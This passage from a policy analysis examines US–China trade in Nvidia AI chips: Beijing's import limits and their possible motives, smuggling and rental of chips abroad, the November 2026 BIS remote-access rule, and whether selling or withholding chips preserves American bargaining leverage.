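| H200s reported on the mainland | November 2026 | About 10,000 for each of several firms | CNA |

The order figures come from Reuters, as relayed by ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. The licensing figures come from a House committee, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The licensing figures also cover AMD's MI325X and buyers outside China with Chinese parent companies, so not all of the 879,868 chips would have needed Beijing's permission. Washington also limited sales, as BIS had approved only about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell.

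On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed products to China from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that these products had brought in $2.4 billion in the quarter just ended and that the company's forecast now included no revenue from them. Kress gave no reason, and Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* adds that she did not say whether the halt was permanent. The halt might have had as much to do with the spying scandal around Huang as with Beijing.

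ServerNews gives a price of about $27,000 per H200. At that price, her revenue figure of $2.4 billion would cover nearly 90,000 chips, which looks like more than the reported deliveries of several lots of 10,000. Nvidia may have counted some chips in Hong Kong as sold, or charged more than it planned in December 2025, or the press may have missed some deliveries. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at the same price, so Nvidia had probably not yet sold most of them.

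Washington had not withdrawn its permission. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions. Trump said the same day that he wanted China to get only older chips and that "we don't mind if none go", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China* (2026). He was also negotiating what he called a "very comprehensive deal" with Beijing, according to The News International's *Trump says only older US chips should go to China* (2026).

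Three days later a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether it was in talks to buy such chips. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said only that China had already made its position on US export controls clear, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. Huang got his job back at Trump's urging, 11 days after Nvidia announced his resignation. On 1 December he argued to lawmakers that Nvidia should still be able to sell in China within national security limits, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

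### How import approval works

A Chinese company that wants to buy H200s needs permission from both Washington and Beijing. Washington is concerned with who will use the chips, and its licence terms require the buyer to screen its customers so that barred parties cannot access the chips remotely. Beijing is more interested in what the chips are for and whether a Chinese product would do.

In China, a company that wants to buy Nvidia chips applies to the National Development and Reform Commission, which decides case by case. The company has to state how many chips it needs and why. According to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), it must also explain why it cannot use a locally made chip instead. Training is the accepted reason, since Chinese accelerators are weakest there. For inference, officials want companies to turn to Chinese processors first. Approved shipments still have to clear customs.

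Hong Kong lies outside the mainland's customs border, so a company can take delivery of chips there without a mainland import permit. The US treats the city as part of China for export controls, so chips delivered there count as exported to China even though they have not been imported into the mainland.

Regulators told companies they may run the chips in Hong Kong, but Tom's Hardware reports that the city cannot supply the electricity. At their rated maximum of 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would draw 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. Mainland engineers would also have to use the chips over a network, and the American terms require the buyer to police remote use.

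BIS still presumes denial for transfers of licensed chips within China, so a firm that Beijing turns down could not simply pass its H200s to one that Beijing has approved. The number of usable chips is therefore smaller than either government's total, because it covers only buyers that have both permissions, and for each of them only the smaller of the two amounts. Tencent had American licences for 150,000 chips, counting its subsidiaries, and had received about 10,000 by August.

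These limits cap X, the part of the offer that Beijing lets in, in the formula for bargaining value. Letting in 200,000 H200s would have added about 23% to the computing power Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, compared with 114% for the million in the earlier example. If value grows with the logarithm of supply, Beijing's limit cuts the value of the million-chip offer by nearly three-quarters. Whether a negotiator could get the limit raised depends on why Beijing set it.

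### A tactic to obtain better chips

The Council on Foreign Relations called Beijing's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". It argued that China's own production was so small that any American chip would have added badly needed computing power. Beijing was therefore either holding out for something stronger or, far less likely, did not understand how short of chips it was.

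If Beijing rejected the H20 in August 2025 to get a better chip, it should have accepted the H200, which Trump offered that December and which is about six times as powerful. Instead, Beijing kept the H200 out for most of the following year, then let in a small fraction of what the United States had licensed. The Council was writing only a week after Trump's announcement, before anyone could see how Beijing would respond. The offer seemed at first to support the bargaining explanation, but Trump had other reasons for it too, including Huang's lobbying and, by the Council's own account, fear of Huawei.

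Beijing may have been refusing chips while it waited for the more advanced Blackwell, which Nvidia had been asking Washington for permission to sell. If so, the July easing came at an odd time, because Washington had conceded nothing new. The Information's sources attributed the easing to soaring demand for processors in China. Trump's remark that he would not mind if no chips went to China also suggests that the refusals were not moving him towards allowing Blackwell sales.

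*Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (Burnham, 2025) argues that Washington, fearing for its trade ties, gave China access to the H200 for little in return, when China did not want the chip. Burnham expects the deal not to fundamentally change China's computing power, whereas the Council calculated that three million H200s would be a very large boost. The two claims largely fit together, since Burnham's holds if Beijing admits tens of thousands of the chips and the Council's if it admits millions. Burnham's argument is the bigger problem for bargaining over AI risk, because Beijing will not readily accept limits on training in exchange for chips it was offered for little in return and has mostly turned down.

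If the refusals are a bluff, China's need for chips is as great as the production figures imply, and Washington can wait for Beijing to stop refusing. Further evidence of a bluff came on 17 November, when China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against new American limits on renting advanced chips abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Beijing plainly wants its firms to have access to computing power from Nvidia's best chips. But it objects to nearly every American control, so the protest is weak evidence of how much it would concede for that access.

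The Council considered only two explanations, a bluff and a mistake. Beijing could also know exactly how short of chips its firms are and accept the shortage in order to build its own chip industry.

### Protecting demand for Chinese chips

A government acting on that motive would block Nvidia chips only where a Chinese chip is good enough. It would first restrict the buyers it controls most directly, require companies to buy domestic chips alongside foreign ones, and relax these rules when shortages threatened its AI industry.

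Beijing barred foreign chips from state-funded data centres and considered tying H200 imports to purchases of Chinese accelerators. In July 2026 it eased the rules for training but reserved inference for domestic processors. According to the Financial Times, the order to keep most of the chips outside the mainland was meant to help Chinese chipmakers grow. Analysts quoted by Feng called the easing a "middle-ground solution" that would give domestic firms time to develop their own leading chips.

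Protecting Chinese chipmakers makes more sense as a policy for later years than for 2026, because Huawei's order book is full and a few hundred thousand H200s would have taken few sales from it. A lab with plenty of H200s has little reason to spend months adapting its software to Ascend, as DeepSeek did for its V4 model. Huawei needs that work from its customers more than it needs their orders in 2026. Scarcity also lets Chinese chipmakers charge more, as Huawei has done for the 950DT, and the extra profit can pay for new capacity. Smaller designers, such as Cambricon and Moore Threads, may need protection more than Huawei does.

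ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker than the H200 and need no American licence. If Beijing lets them all in, it will be protecting its chipmakers from the H200 while exposing them to millions of cheaper Nvidia cards, an inconsistency that is hard to explain. It had stopped firms from buying a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D, a year earlier.

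Huawei had planned its Ascend 960 for the end of 2027, but according to The Indian Express it has moved the training version, the 960DT, forward to the first quarter of that year. On paper, the 960DT should match the H200's speed. If protection is Beijing's main motive, it should then tighten its permissions for training as well, at least once Huawei can supply the 960DT in quantity. If Beijing admits the Hong Kong stock instead, protection is less likely to be the main motive.

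Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases reduce the value of offering China finished accelerators but don't affect the value of other US offers. Beijing admits only the chips that Huawei cannot yet replace, and there are fewer of these every year, so the value falls further than it would from rising domestic output alone. Foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would help Huawei instead of competing with it. This fits Beijing's request in the 2025 trade talks to relax the memory controls, made while it was telling firms not to buy Nvidia's processors. A US negotiator who wanted a real concession on AI risk would do better to offer memory than H200s, if Washington were willing to strengthen Huawei.

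### Fear of dependence and of tampering

Beijing has said more about security than about industrial policy. Officials gave security as the reason for summoning Nvidia in July 2025 and for the August directive, and The Straits Times lists cybersecurity among their reasons for holding back the H200. Two fears are involved, and they would lead to different policies. One is that Nvidia or the US government could track a chip, switch it off or read what it processes. The other is that Washington could cut off sales after Chinese companies had come to rely on the chips.

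If Beijing's limits came from fear of tampering, they should depend on who uses the chip, be strictest for government systems, and apply equally to all Nvidia products. The rule on state-funded data centres fits this pattern, but much else doesn't. Beijing let some of the country's most important AI companies use H200s for training, which is among their most valuable work, and reserved more routine inference for Chinese chips. It raised no reported security objection to the RTX Pro 5500 order. The Decoder mentions reports that the US was putting tracking devices in AI hardware bound for China, and the American terms may have increased suspicion by requiring every H200 to pass through the United States first. But Beijing accepted the first deliveries in August under those terms.

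Beijing's worry about depending on American chips is better supported. Washington stopped H20 sales in 2025, then allowed them again three months later. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping H200s that Washington had licensed. Several of the buyers could also lose access for political reasons. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that in June 2026, after BIS had licensed purchases by Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, the Pentagon added the three companies to its list of those accused of aiding China's military. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025. Huang has also argued publicly that selling to China makes it dependent on American technology, which could discourage Beijing from buying.

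Beijing's behaviour is close to what one would expect from a government that fears dependence on foreign chips. Such a government would still buy them, but it would cap their share, keep its domestic suppliers busy and not let any large system depend entirely on imports. Beijing's behaviour is also close to what a government would do to protect its chipmakers from competition, and the record so far is not enough to tell the two motives apart. They reinforce each other, because a government worried about being cut off wants a domestic industry, which needs customers.

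The difference matters for a deal because Washington could reduce Beijing's fear of dependence. Beijing would value a chip offer more if it trusted that supplies would continue, for example under a written multi-year arrangement approved by Congress. The past two years have given it little reason for that trust, so it would place more value on goods that stay useful if relations break down. That favours lithography machines, which Washington would find hardest to take back, over accelerators, which would keep running but lose software updates and spare parts.

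If Beijing truly feared tampering, though, no promise of supply would help, and X would stay near zero for every Nvidia chip until Chinese engineers were satisfied that the hardware had not been tampered with.

### What Chinese firms would pay, and what Beijing would

Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by the end of 2025, according to ServerNews, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. At $27,000 each, those orders were worth more than $54 billion. ByteDance alone was reportedly planning to spend about 100 billion yuan ($14.3 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Beijing allowed it. Buyers found the $27,000 price attractive because it was about 15% below what unofficial dealers charged, and unofficial prices have since risen much higher.

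These orders are probably a little larger than real need, because companies that expect rationing ask for more than they can use and pay little until the chips arrive. Even so, American firms could have sold far more H200s than either government allowed.

Beijing has to weigh two concerns that do not appear in ByteDance's accounts, the customers Huawei would lose and the risk that Washington will cut off supplies in a crisis. Its handling of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong gives a rough idea of how much these concerns matter to it. The chips were equivalent to about 68% of Huawei's expected output for 2026, and the US had already licensed them. Beijing kept most of them out of the mainland even while DeepSeek was cutting off its free users for lack of capacity.

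Beijing may still value the chips. It may be delaying them rather than refusing them, and a stock so close to the border could be a useful reserve if relations broke down, unless Nvidia's halt takes it away. The July easing shows that pressure from companies can change the government's mind. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer quoted by Feng, explained the easing by saying that domestic chips were unlikely to close the gap in computing power soon. If Chinese HBM comes late or the 960DT disappoints, officials could quickly raise the permitted number because they would have no published rule to repeal.

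Only the Chinese government can sign a deal that trades chips for cooperation, and such a deal would affect Chinese firms unevenly. A limit on training would bind the labs that most want H200s for training, so ByteDance or DeepSeek might welcome the chips but fight the limit. Huawei would not be directly bound by limits on AI development, but it would have reason to oppose the chip imports. American negotiators therefore cannot infer from the price of an H200 server in Shenzhen how much Beijing would concede for the chips.

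## Smuggled, rented and export-compliant chips

Chinese firms also get Nvidia computing power without any concession from Washington, by buying smuggled chips, renting chips in data centres abroad and ordering weaker cards that need no American licence. In the formula for bargaining value, these supplies are part of R, and the larger R is, the less Beijing would concede for X, the chips in the offer. Smugglers and foreign data centres also supply the B300, which is better than anything Washington is offering. It has about 3.4 times the H200's total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS uses to set its limits.

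### Smuggled chips

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled accelerators, because neither buyers nor sellers report the trade. Prices give indirect evidence of how freely the chips move. At the end of 2025, an eight-chip B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China, only about 14% more than the US price of $500,000. Within months the Chinese price had reached about 7 million yuan ($1 million), roughly 80% above the US price, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (2026).

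Reuters's sources blamed the higher price on a crackdown on smuggling. In March 2026, US authorities prosecuted Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and black-market supply dried up. The small premium before then suggests that smuggled servers had been fairly easy to get. Demand was also rising, so reduced smuggling explains only part of the price increase. Alibaba's Qwen and two other Chinese model developers reported that use of their models had grown six- or sevenfold since December.

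A smuggled chip is worth less to its buyer than a licensed one. Nvidia doesn't service or support diverted systems, and many large Chinese companies avoid having Nvidia hardware on their books for fear of American sanctions. ByteDance would therefore gain from a legal H200 even if it could find a smuggled one.

Dealers' offers show a small part of the stock. *H200 Spot "Cleared by the Hour"* (2026), based on dealers' messages that the price-reporting firm Shanghai Metals Market reviewed from 14 to 17 September 2026, lists batches of 256, 128, 30 and eight H200 servers, about 3,400 chips in all. Most of these probably came through unofficial channels, since Beijing had let in only small lots for named companies. The batches equal about 0.4% of Huawei's expected output for 2026. They can't support an estimate for the year, because they are a few days' offers seen by one firm, and several dealers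 may have advertised the same servers.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the alleged spy in the scandal around Jensen Huang to Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that the US government reportedly wanted to blacklist. The article gives no chip numbers.

### What unofficial prices show

The price of an eight-chip H200 server in China has roughly tripled in a year. The table gives dealers' quotes, mostly from Shanghai Metals Market. For late October, EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports only that a quote had roughly tripled in a year, which implies more than 6 million yuan.

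| Period | Quote for an eight-chip H200 server (million yuan) |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.1–2.2 (the low point) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 4.8–5.0 |
| Late August to early September 2026 | 5.35–5.45 |
| Mid-September 2026 | 5.75–5.78 |
| Late October 2026 | about 6.3–6.6 (implied) |

Nvidia planned to charge $27,000 per H200, so the eight chips would cost about 1.5 million yuan, excluding the rest of the server. Quotes four times as high are strong evidence that some buyers want more chips than they can get, but weaker evidence of how much a large shipment would be worth.

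On 21 October a university bought two H200 cards for 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes. Eight at that price would cost 3.5 million yuan, a little over half the late-October asking price for a server. Differences in equipment may explain much of the gap. In September, servers built around the plug-in version of the H200 sold for 4.1 to 4.2 million yuan, while those with faster links between the chips cost 5.66 million, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *5090 Complete Machine 620,000, H200 HGX Up 6%*. Even the university paid more than twice Nvidia's planned price.

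The market is also thin. About 58% of the supply that Shanghai Metals Market recorded came in lots of 32 servers or more, while about 60% of inquiries were for fewer than ten. A small buyer in a hurry may pay more than any large buyer would. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would fill 75,000 servers, which would cost 450 billion yuan at 6 million yuan each. ByteDance, the largest known customer, had planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026. If Beijing released the Hong Kong stock, the price would fall steeply.

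Rents are a better guide to what the chips earn in use. A B300 server rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month in early 2026. At that rent, an owner who bought the server for 7 million yuan would need about three years to recover the cost, not counting electricity. DeepSeek's founder had estimated the payback period for Nvidia servers at about ten months. His company may earn more from each server than a landlord does, or he may have assumed a lower purchase price. Prices of servers built with Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, rose 13% between late August and mid-September while rents stayed flat. Some buyers seem to be paying for protection against future shortages as well as for present use.

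Beijing could lower all these prices at any time by letting in the chips held in Hong Kong, so the prices do not measure how much Beijing would concede.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best Nvidia chips after 2022, but for several years they could apparently rent them. A Chinese lab can train a model on chips in Malaysia without importing them, so renting also avoids Beijing's import limits. The trade shows up in customs data, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced American AI chips. The size of the rental trade can't be determined from import figures, because some of the chips served other customers and some probably went on to China.

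American law was unclear on whether export controls covered renting chips. In October 2023, BIS restricted exports to third countries of chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, without stating whether renting counted. It had also advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to treat it as a warning sign of military use if a data centre trained models for Chinese firms, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), but it did not ban such rentals.

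### The November 2026 rule

BIS filed an interim final rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, effective three days later. The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips, or servers containing them, when the supplier knows they will go to a data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The limit covers all customers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* converts the limit to about 758 H200s or 223 B300s. DeepSeek's reported stock, equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, is about 26 times the limit.

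WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and notes that it applies to anyone who holds the chips, including operators that did not import them. If a data centre in Thailand starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. BIS also counts the capacity of linked data centres together. Operators that already served Chinese firms above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue.

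The rule requires an exporter to obtain the data centre's records on who rents from it and who owns those renters. If the data centre cannot or will not provide them, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. The rule can also apply to a company outside China that rents chips to train models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

BIS's main exception is for data centres that give Chinese firms computing power only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, services and content. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, and the system may not generate new content. The exception could help ByteDance and Alibaba, which need many chips for recommendations. Any work they move abroad would free chips at home for other models.

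The rule's text does not cover chips in American data centres, because nobody has exported them. Under the rule, BIS will also review applications case by case instead of presuming denial, so officials can approve rentals. This gives Washington a concession it could later withdraw.

Under a separate requirement, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for, because BIS sees a higher risk of smuggling there. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier sends monthly reports stating the parties, product and quantity, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight adds that the United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement, with an exception for approved companies. The Vanguard USA reports that Washington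 may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

BIS also claims that some earlier rentals were already illegal. It says the 2023 phrase "for an entity" already covered a data centre that devoted more than half its computing power to a Chinese company, and it invites violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about past deployments contestable, but they could still frighten operators into dropping Chinese customers before any court rules on them.

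The legal basis for the new controls is also uncertain. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. BIS had earlier pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control cloud services. The House passed the bill, but the Senate had not by late November, and the bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't act before the new Congress convenes in January 2027. A court could therefore find that BIS has no authority over part of what the rule restricts, and Chinese firms would regain that supply without conceding anything.

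### Nvidia's limits and location checks

Nvidia had already set its own limit before the rule came out. Citing CNBC, Singh reports in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* that Nvidia refused to sell chips to cloud companies that rented more than half their processors to Chinese firms. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes a requirement that 51% of a customer's revenue come from outside China. A company could pass one test and fail the other if its Chinese customers pay more per chip.

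After the rule, the companies that sell Nvidia's chips went further than Nvidia or BIS, telling smaller cloud providers to exclude Chinese customers entirely if they wanted more chips. Two people told CNBC that sellers were also looking for new buyers for processors meant for data centres that would have served Chinese firms. If these sellers are typical, the rule is cutting rented capacity before the 90 days are up, and by more than its threshold requires.

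Location checks would help against smuggling but not against renting. In one method, a server at a known place sends a coded message to a chip and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. The check could show that a chip declared in Singapore had left the region, but not that a Chinese lab was renting one that had stayed there, so BIS relies on customer records to detect renting. Location checks could also make licensed chips less attractive to Beijing, whose regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over fears of hidden tracking functions. That would lower both X and R.

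### The RTX Pro 5500 orders

The RTX Pro 5500 is a graphics card for professional computers that Nvidia can sell to China without a special licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of them at about $11,400 each, or over $35 billion in total, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Orders from all Chinese customers exceed six million. Nvidia has indicated that it can make no more than three million for the whole world in 2027.

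Chinese buyers will get only a small part of what they ordered. Reuters's sources expected 5% to 10%. Bloomberg reported that about 1% would arrive over the next few months and 700,000 cards by the end of 2027, according to *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* (Stockton, 2026). The estimates roughly agree over the longer period, since 700,000 is about 12% of the six million cards ordered.

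Each card adds little computing power. BIS requires a licence for workstation cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and an H100 has 15,832, so a card that needs no licence provides at most 0.3 H100e. The 700,000 cards would add at most about 0.2 million H100e by the end of 2027, about a quarter of Huawei's expected output for 2026. All six million would have added at most 1.8 million H100e, twice Huawei's expected output.

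Companies want such a weak card partly because its memory is cheap. At $11,400, the card costs at least $37,600 per H100e, compared with $27,000 for an H200, so it is a poor substitute for training. But it has 84 GB of memory, about 40% more per dollar than the H200, though of a slower type. The buyers mainly want to run existing models, which need a lot of memory, and when Beijing approves H200s, it reserves that work for Chinese chips. The cards therefore compete more with Huawei's inference chips than with the American offer of H200s for training.

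### What closing the routes does to the offer

Even without firm estimates of smuggling and renting, one can calculate how much they matter. The table shows the results if Huawei makes 0.88 million H100e in 2026, Washington offers a million H200s and Beijing admits them all, and value grows with the logarithm of supply. The amounts in the first column are illustrative.

| Supply by other routes (million H100e) | Increase from the offer | Value compared with no other supply |
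|---|---|---|
| 0 | 114% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 88% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 72% |
| 1 | 53% | 56% |

If smuggled and rented chips gave China a million H100e a year, the offer would lose almost half its value. Halving that supply would raise the offer's value by 28%. The increase would be larger for labs that rent B300s, because a licensed H200 is a worse chip and they would want it only if they lost access to B300s.

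Closing these routes could also lead Beijing to allow in more of the chips on offer. While ByteDance and DeepSeek can rent chips abroad, Beijing can protect Huawei without greatly slowing their research. If they lost that capacity, they would have more reason to press officials to release the stock in Hong Kong. Companies' demand for processors seems to have put similar pressure on officials in July. Beijing might instead accept slower progress for a time, especially if it expects a court to overturn the rule.

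Closing the routes also pushes Chinese labs towards Huawei, which is a drawback for Washington. A lab that loses its rented Nvidia chips has to move its software from CUDA to Ascend, and that work improves Huawei's tools. The shortage of HBM would keep Huawei from filling the gap before 2028, but the better software would make Nvidia's chips less necessary once Huawei's output grows. US negotiators would thus have the most leverage in the first year or two after the routes close. Later, they would have less than if Chinese labs had kept renting Nvidia chips.

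## Whether selling or withholding chips preserves leverage

Cutting Chinese labs off from Nvidia makes Nvidia's chips more valuable to them but also pushes them towards Huawei. The American debate over chip exports is about which effect is larger. Under the scarcity theory, Washington has leverage because China is short of computing power, so each chip sold without a concession in return reduces that leverage. Under the dependence theory, the leverage comes from China's reliance on a continued supply of American chips, and withholding them weakens it because Chinese firms find substitutes.

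The economist Albert Hirschman set out an early version of the dependence theory in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He argued that a country gains power over its trading partners through its ability to stop the trade, and that this power is greatest when the partners gain a lot from the trade and would need a long time to replace it. He also saw that trade creates allies inside the partner country, because businesses that depend on it press their own government to stay on good terms with the supplier. One of his main cases was Nazi Germany's trade with the smaller states of south-eastern Europe.

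### Where the theories part

Hirschman's gain from trade corresponds to B in the formula for bargaining value. Both theories can use the same B, but they differ over how a sale today affects it in later years.

If Washington sold China a million H200s in 2026 for money alone, those chips would still be in use when it made its next offer, making additional chips less valuable to China. If Huawei produces the expected 0.88 million H100e and V is logarithmic, a second million H200s would be worth only 56% as much as the first. The scarcity theory depends on this decline in value.

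Selling could still preserve leverage if it held back China's own chip industry. For the next offer to keep its full value, each H200 sold would have to displace one H100e of Chinese supply over its working life, either because Huawei made fewer chips or because immature software got less performance from its chips. Selling reduces leverage if sales displace less than that, and withholding reduces it if they would displace more.

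The displacement must be close to zero now, because Huawei cannot fill the orders it already has. The dependence theory is more plausible for later in the decade. Sales of a million H200s would break even if they displaced a total of a million H100e, which is only 6–8% of one year's output in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030. Years of easy access to Nvidia chips might keep enough Chinese labs from adapting to Ascend to displace that much, although H200s sold in 2026 would be near the end of their lives by then.

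### The case for selling

Jensen Huang has been the most persistent advocate of selling. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that he said in another interview that US export policy had "already largely backfired". According to the Internet Governance Project, a research group critical of the controls, Huang reasons that China can use its other advantages to assemble computing power from weaker chips, while American firms lose the sales that pay for their research.

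Huang's view coincides with Nvidia's commercial interest, as the project acknowledges. Companies also lobby for controls. The project cites a Reuters report that Micron was a driving force behind the MATCH Act, a bill to align allied restrictions on chipmaking technology with American ones.

The Trump administration adopted a version of Huang's argument in July 2025, when it agreed to license the H20 again and officials spoke of keeping Chinese developers reliant on American technology. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) describes the later H200 decision as a similar attempt to get Chinese companies "hooked" on less powerful Nvidia chips so that they would not develop good ones of their own. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS said in January 2026 that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments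 to China* (2026). But the administration's AI Action Plan, released in the same month as the H20 decision, called for denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries, as David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, points out.

Castro (2026) argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that withholding chips builds up a competitor. In his account, a company will not build a billion-dollar business on technology that the next regulation might take away, so it invests in alternatives it can control. Each customer that leaves an American platform helps finance a Chinese one, and each developer who learns Chinese tools contributes less to American ones. Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), whose supporters include corporations. He concedes that the controls delayed Chinese projects and forced firms to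 accept less capable technology, but he does not count delay as strategic success.

*Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the think tank ITIF, still supports the joint American, Japanese and Dutch limits on chipmaking machines, on the ground that it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". Selling finished chips while withholding the machines is a coherent way to apply the dependence theory, because Chinese firms would have a reason to keep buying chips and would find them hard to replace.

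Political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman coined the term "weaponized interdependence" for a state's use of other countries' reliance on networks it controls. The Internet Governance Project argues that any such use prompts the excluded country to rely less on the network. If that is right, the United States lost some of its leverage when it restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, and more each time it tightened the rules.

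### The case for withholding

The scarcity theory starts from how few chips China can make, a shortage the Council on Foreign Relations expects to grow. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. It adds that they may train on Chinese chips at extra cost when Western ones are hard to obtain, which is the substitution the dependence theory predicts.

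The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, disputes the dependence theory. Nvidia had asked to sell China the B30A, a reduced version of its Blackwell chip, and supporters argued that the sales would take customers from Huawei. The institute answers that production limits Huawei's sales, because controls on chipmaking equipment hold its output well below demand, so American chips would add to China's computing power instead of replacing Huawei's. It also expects Beijing to use procurement rules to guarantee Huawei customers, whatever Washington does.

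Selling as many H200s as the US export cap allows would also raise China's total processing power in 2026 to more than 250% above its projected level, according to *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* by IAPS, an AI policy institute. IAPS calculates that 280,000 H200s would put DeepSeek level with Colossus 2, the data centre of Elon Musk's xAI, as it stood in March 2026. That is 14 times the number of Nvidia chips DeepSeek reports having. These estimates assume that Beijing allows the chips in.

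The institute's argument about factories holds for 2026 and probably until Chinese memory makers produce HBM in quantity. It is weaker in the longer term because it relies on Huawei's capacity staying fixed. Orders help pay for factories, and customers who use Ascend improve its software. The argument about guaranteed demand does not depend on the date, but it needs evidence that Beijing would have protected Huawei even without American controls.

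### Whether the controls created the rival

The first American measures against Huawei in 2019 and the general controls of October 2022 divide Chinese chip policy into three periods. The fund sizes come from ITIF, and the December 2025 rule on machines comes from the Internet Governance Project.

| Period | State support | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2019 | Chip fund of 139 billion yuan (2014) | Huawei starts CANN, its AI software (2018) |
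| 2019 to October 2022 | Fund of 204 billion yuan (2019) | TSMC makes the Ascend 910 until Washington bars it from serving Huawei (2020); Cambricon goes public (2020) |
| Since October 2022 | Fund of 344 billion yuan (2024); new factories must buy at least half their machines from Chinese suppliers (December 2025) | Huawei earns about $7.5 billion from AI chips (2025) |

Beijing was trying to build a chip industry long before the controls. ITIF, which says the controls sped China up, also quotes the historian Chris Miller suggesting that Chinese governments at all levels have probably invested the equivalent of the American CHIPS Act virtually every year since 2014. The second national fund was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second, so spending was already growing and then grew faster. But the funds cover the whole chip industry, and three figures can't show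 how much of the increase came from the controls.

Huawei was also making serious AI chips before the US restricted it. ITIF overstates the change when it claims that the restrictions moved Ascend production to mainland China, because TSMC kept making dies for Huawei through intermediaries.

The controls probably changed Chinese companies' behavior more than Beijing's. Beijing had wanted Chinese chips for years, but Chinese AI companies still relied overwhelmingly on American technology five years ago, as Castro notes. Chinese chipmakers that could buy the best American machines also had little reason to help local suppliers improve worse ones. Those suppliers had less than 15% of the country's market for chipmaking equipment before the controls, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, according to CSIS figures that the Internet Governance Project cites.

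Even in equipment, much of the shift away from American suppliers was to other foreign suppliers. China's imports of chipmaking equipment reached a record $51.1 billion, almost five times the level of a decade earlier, while the American share fell from 23% to 9%. Suppliers in Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore gained share. The American decline may be overstated, because American toolmakers also manufacture in Singapore.

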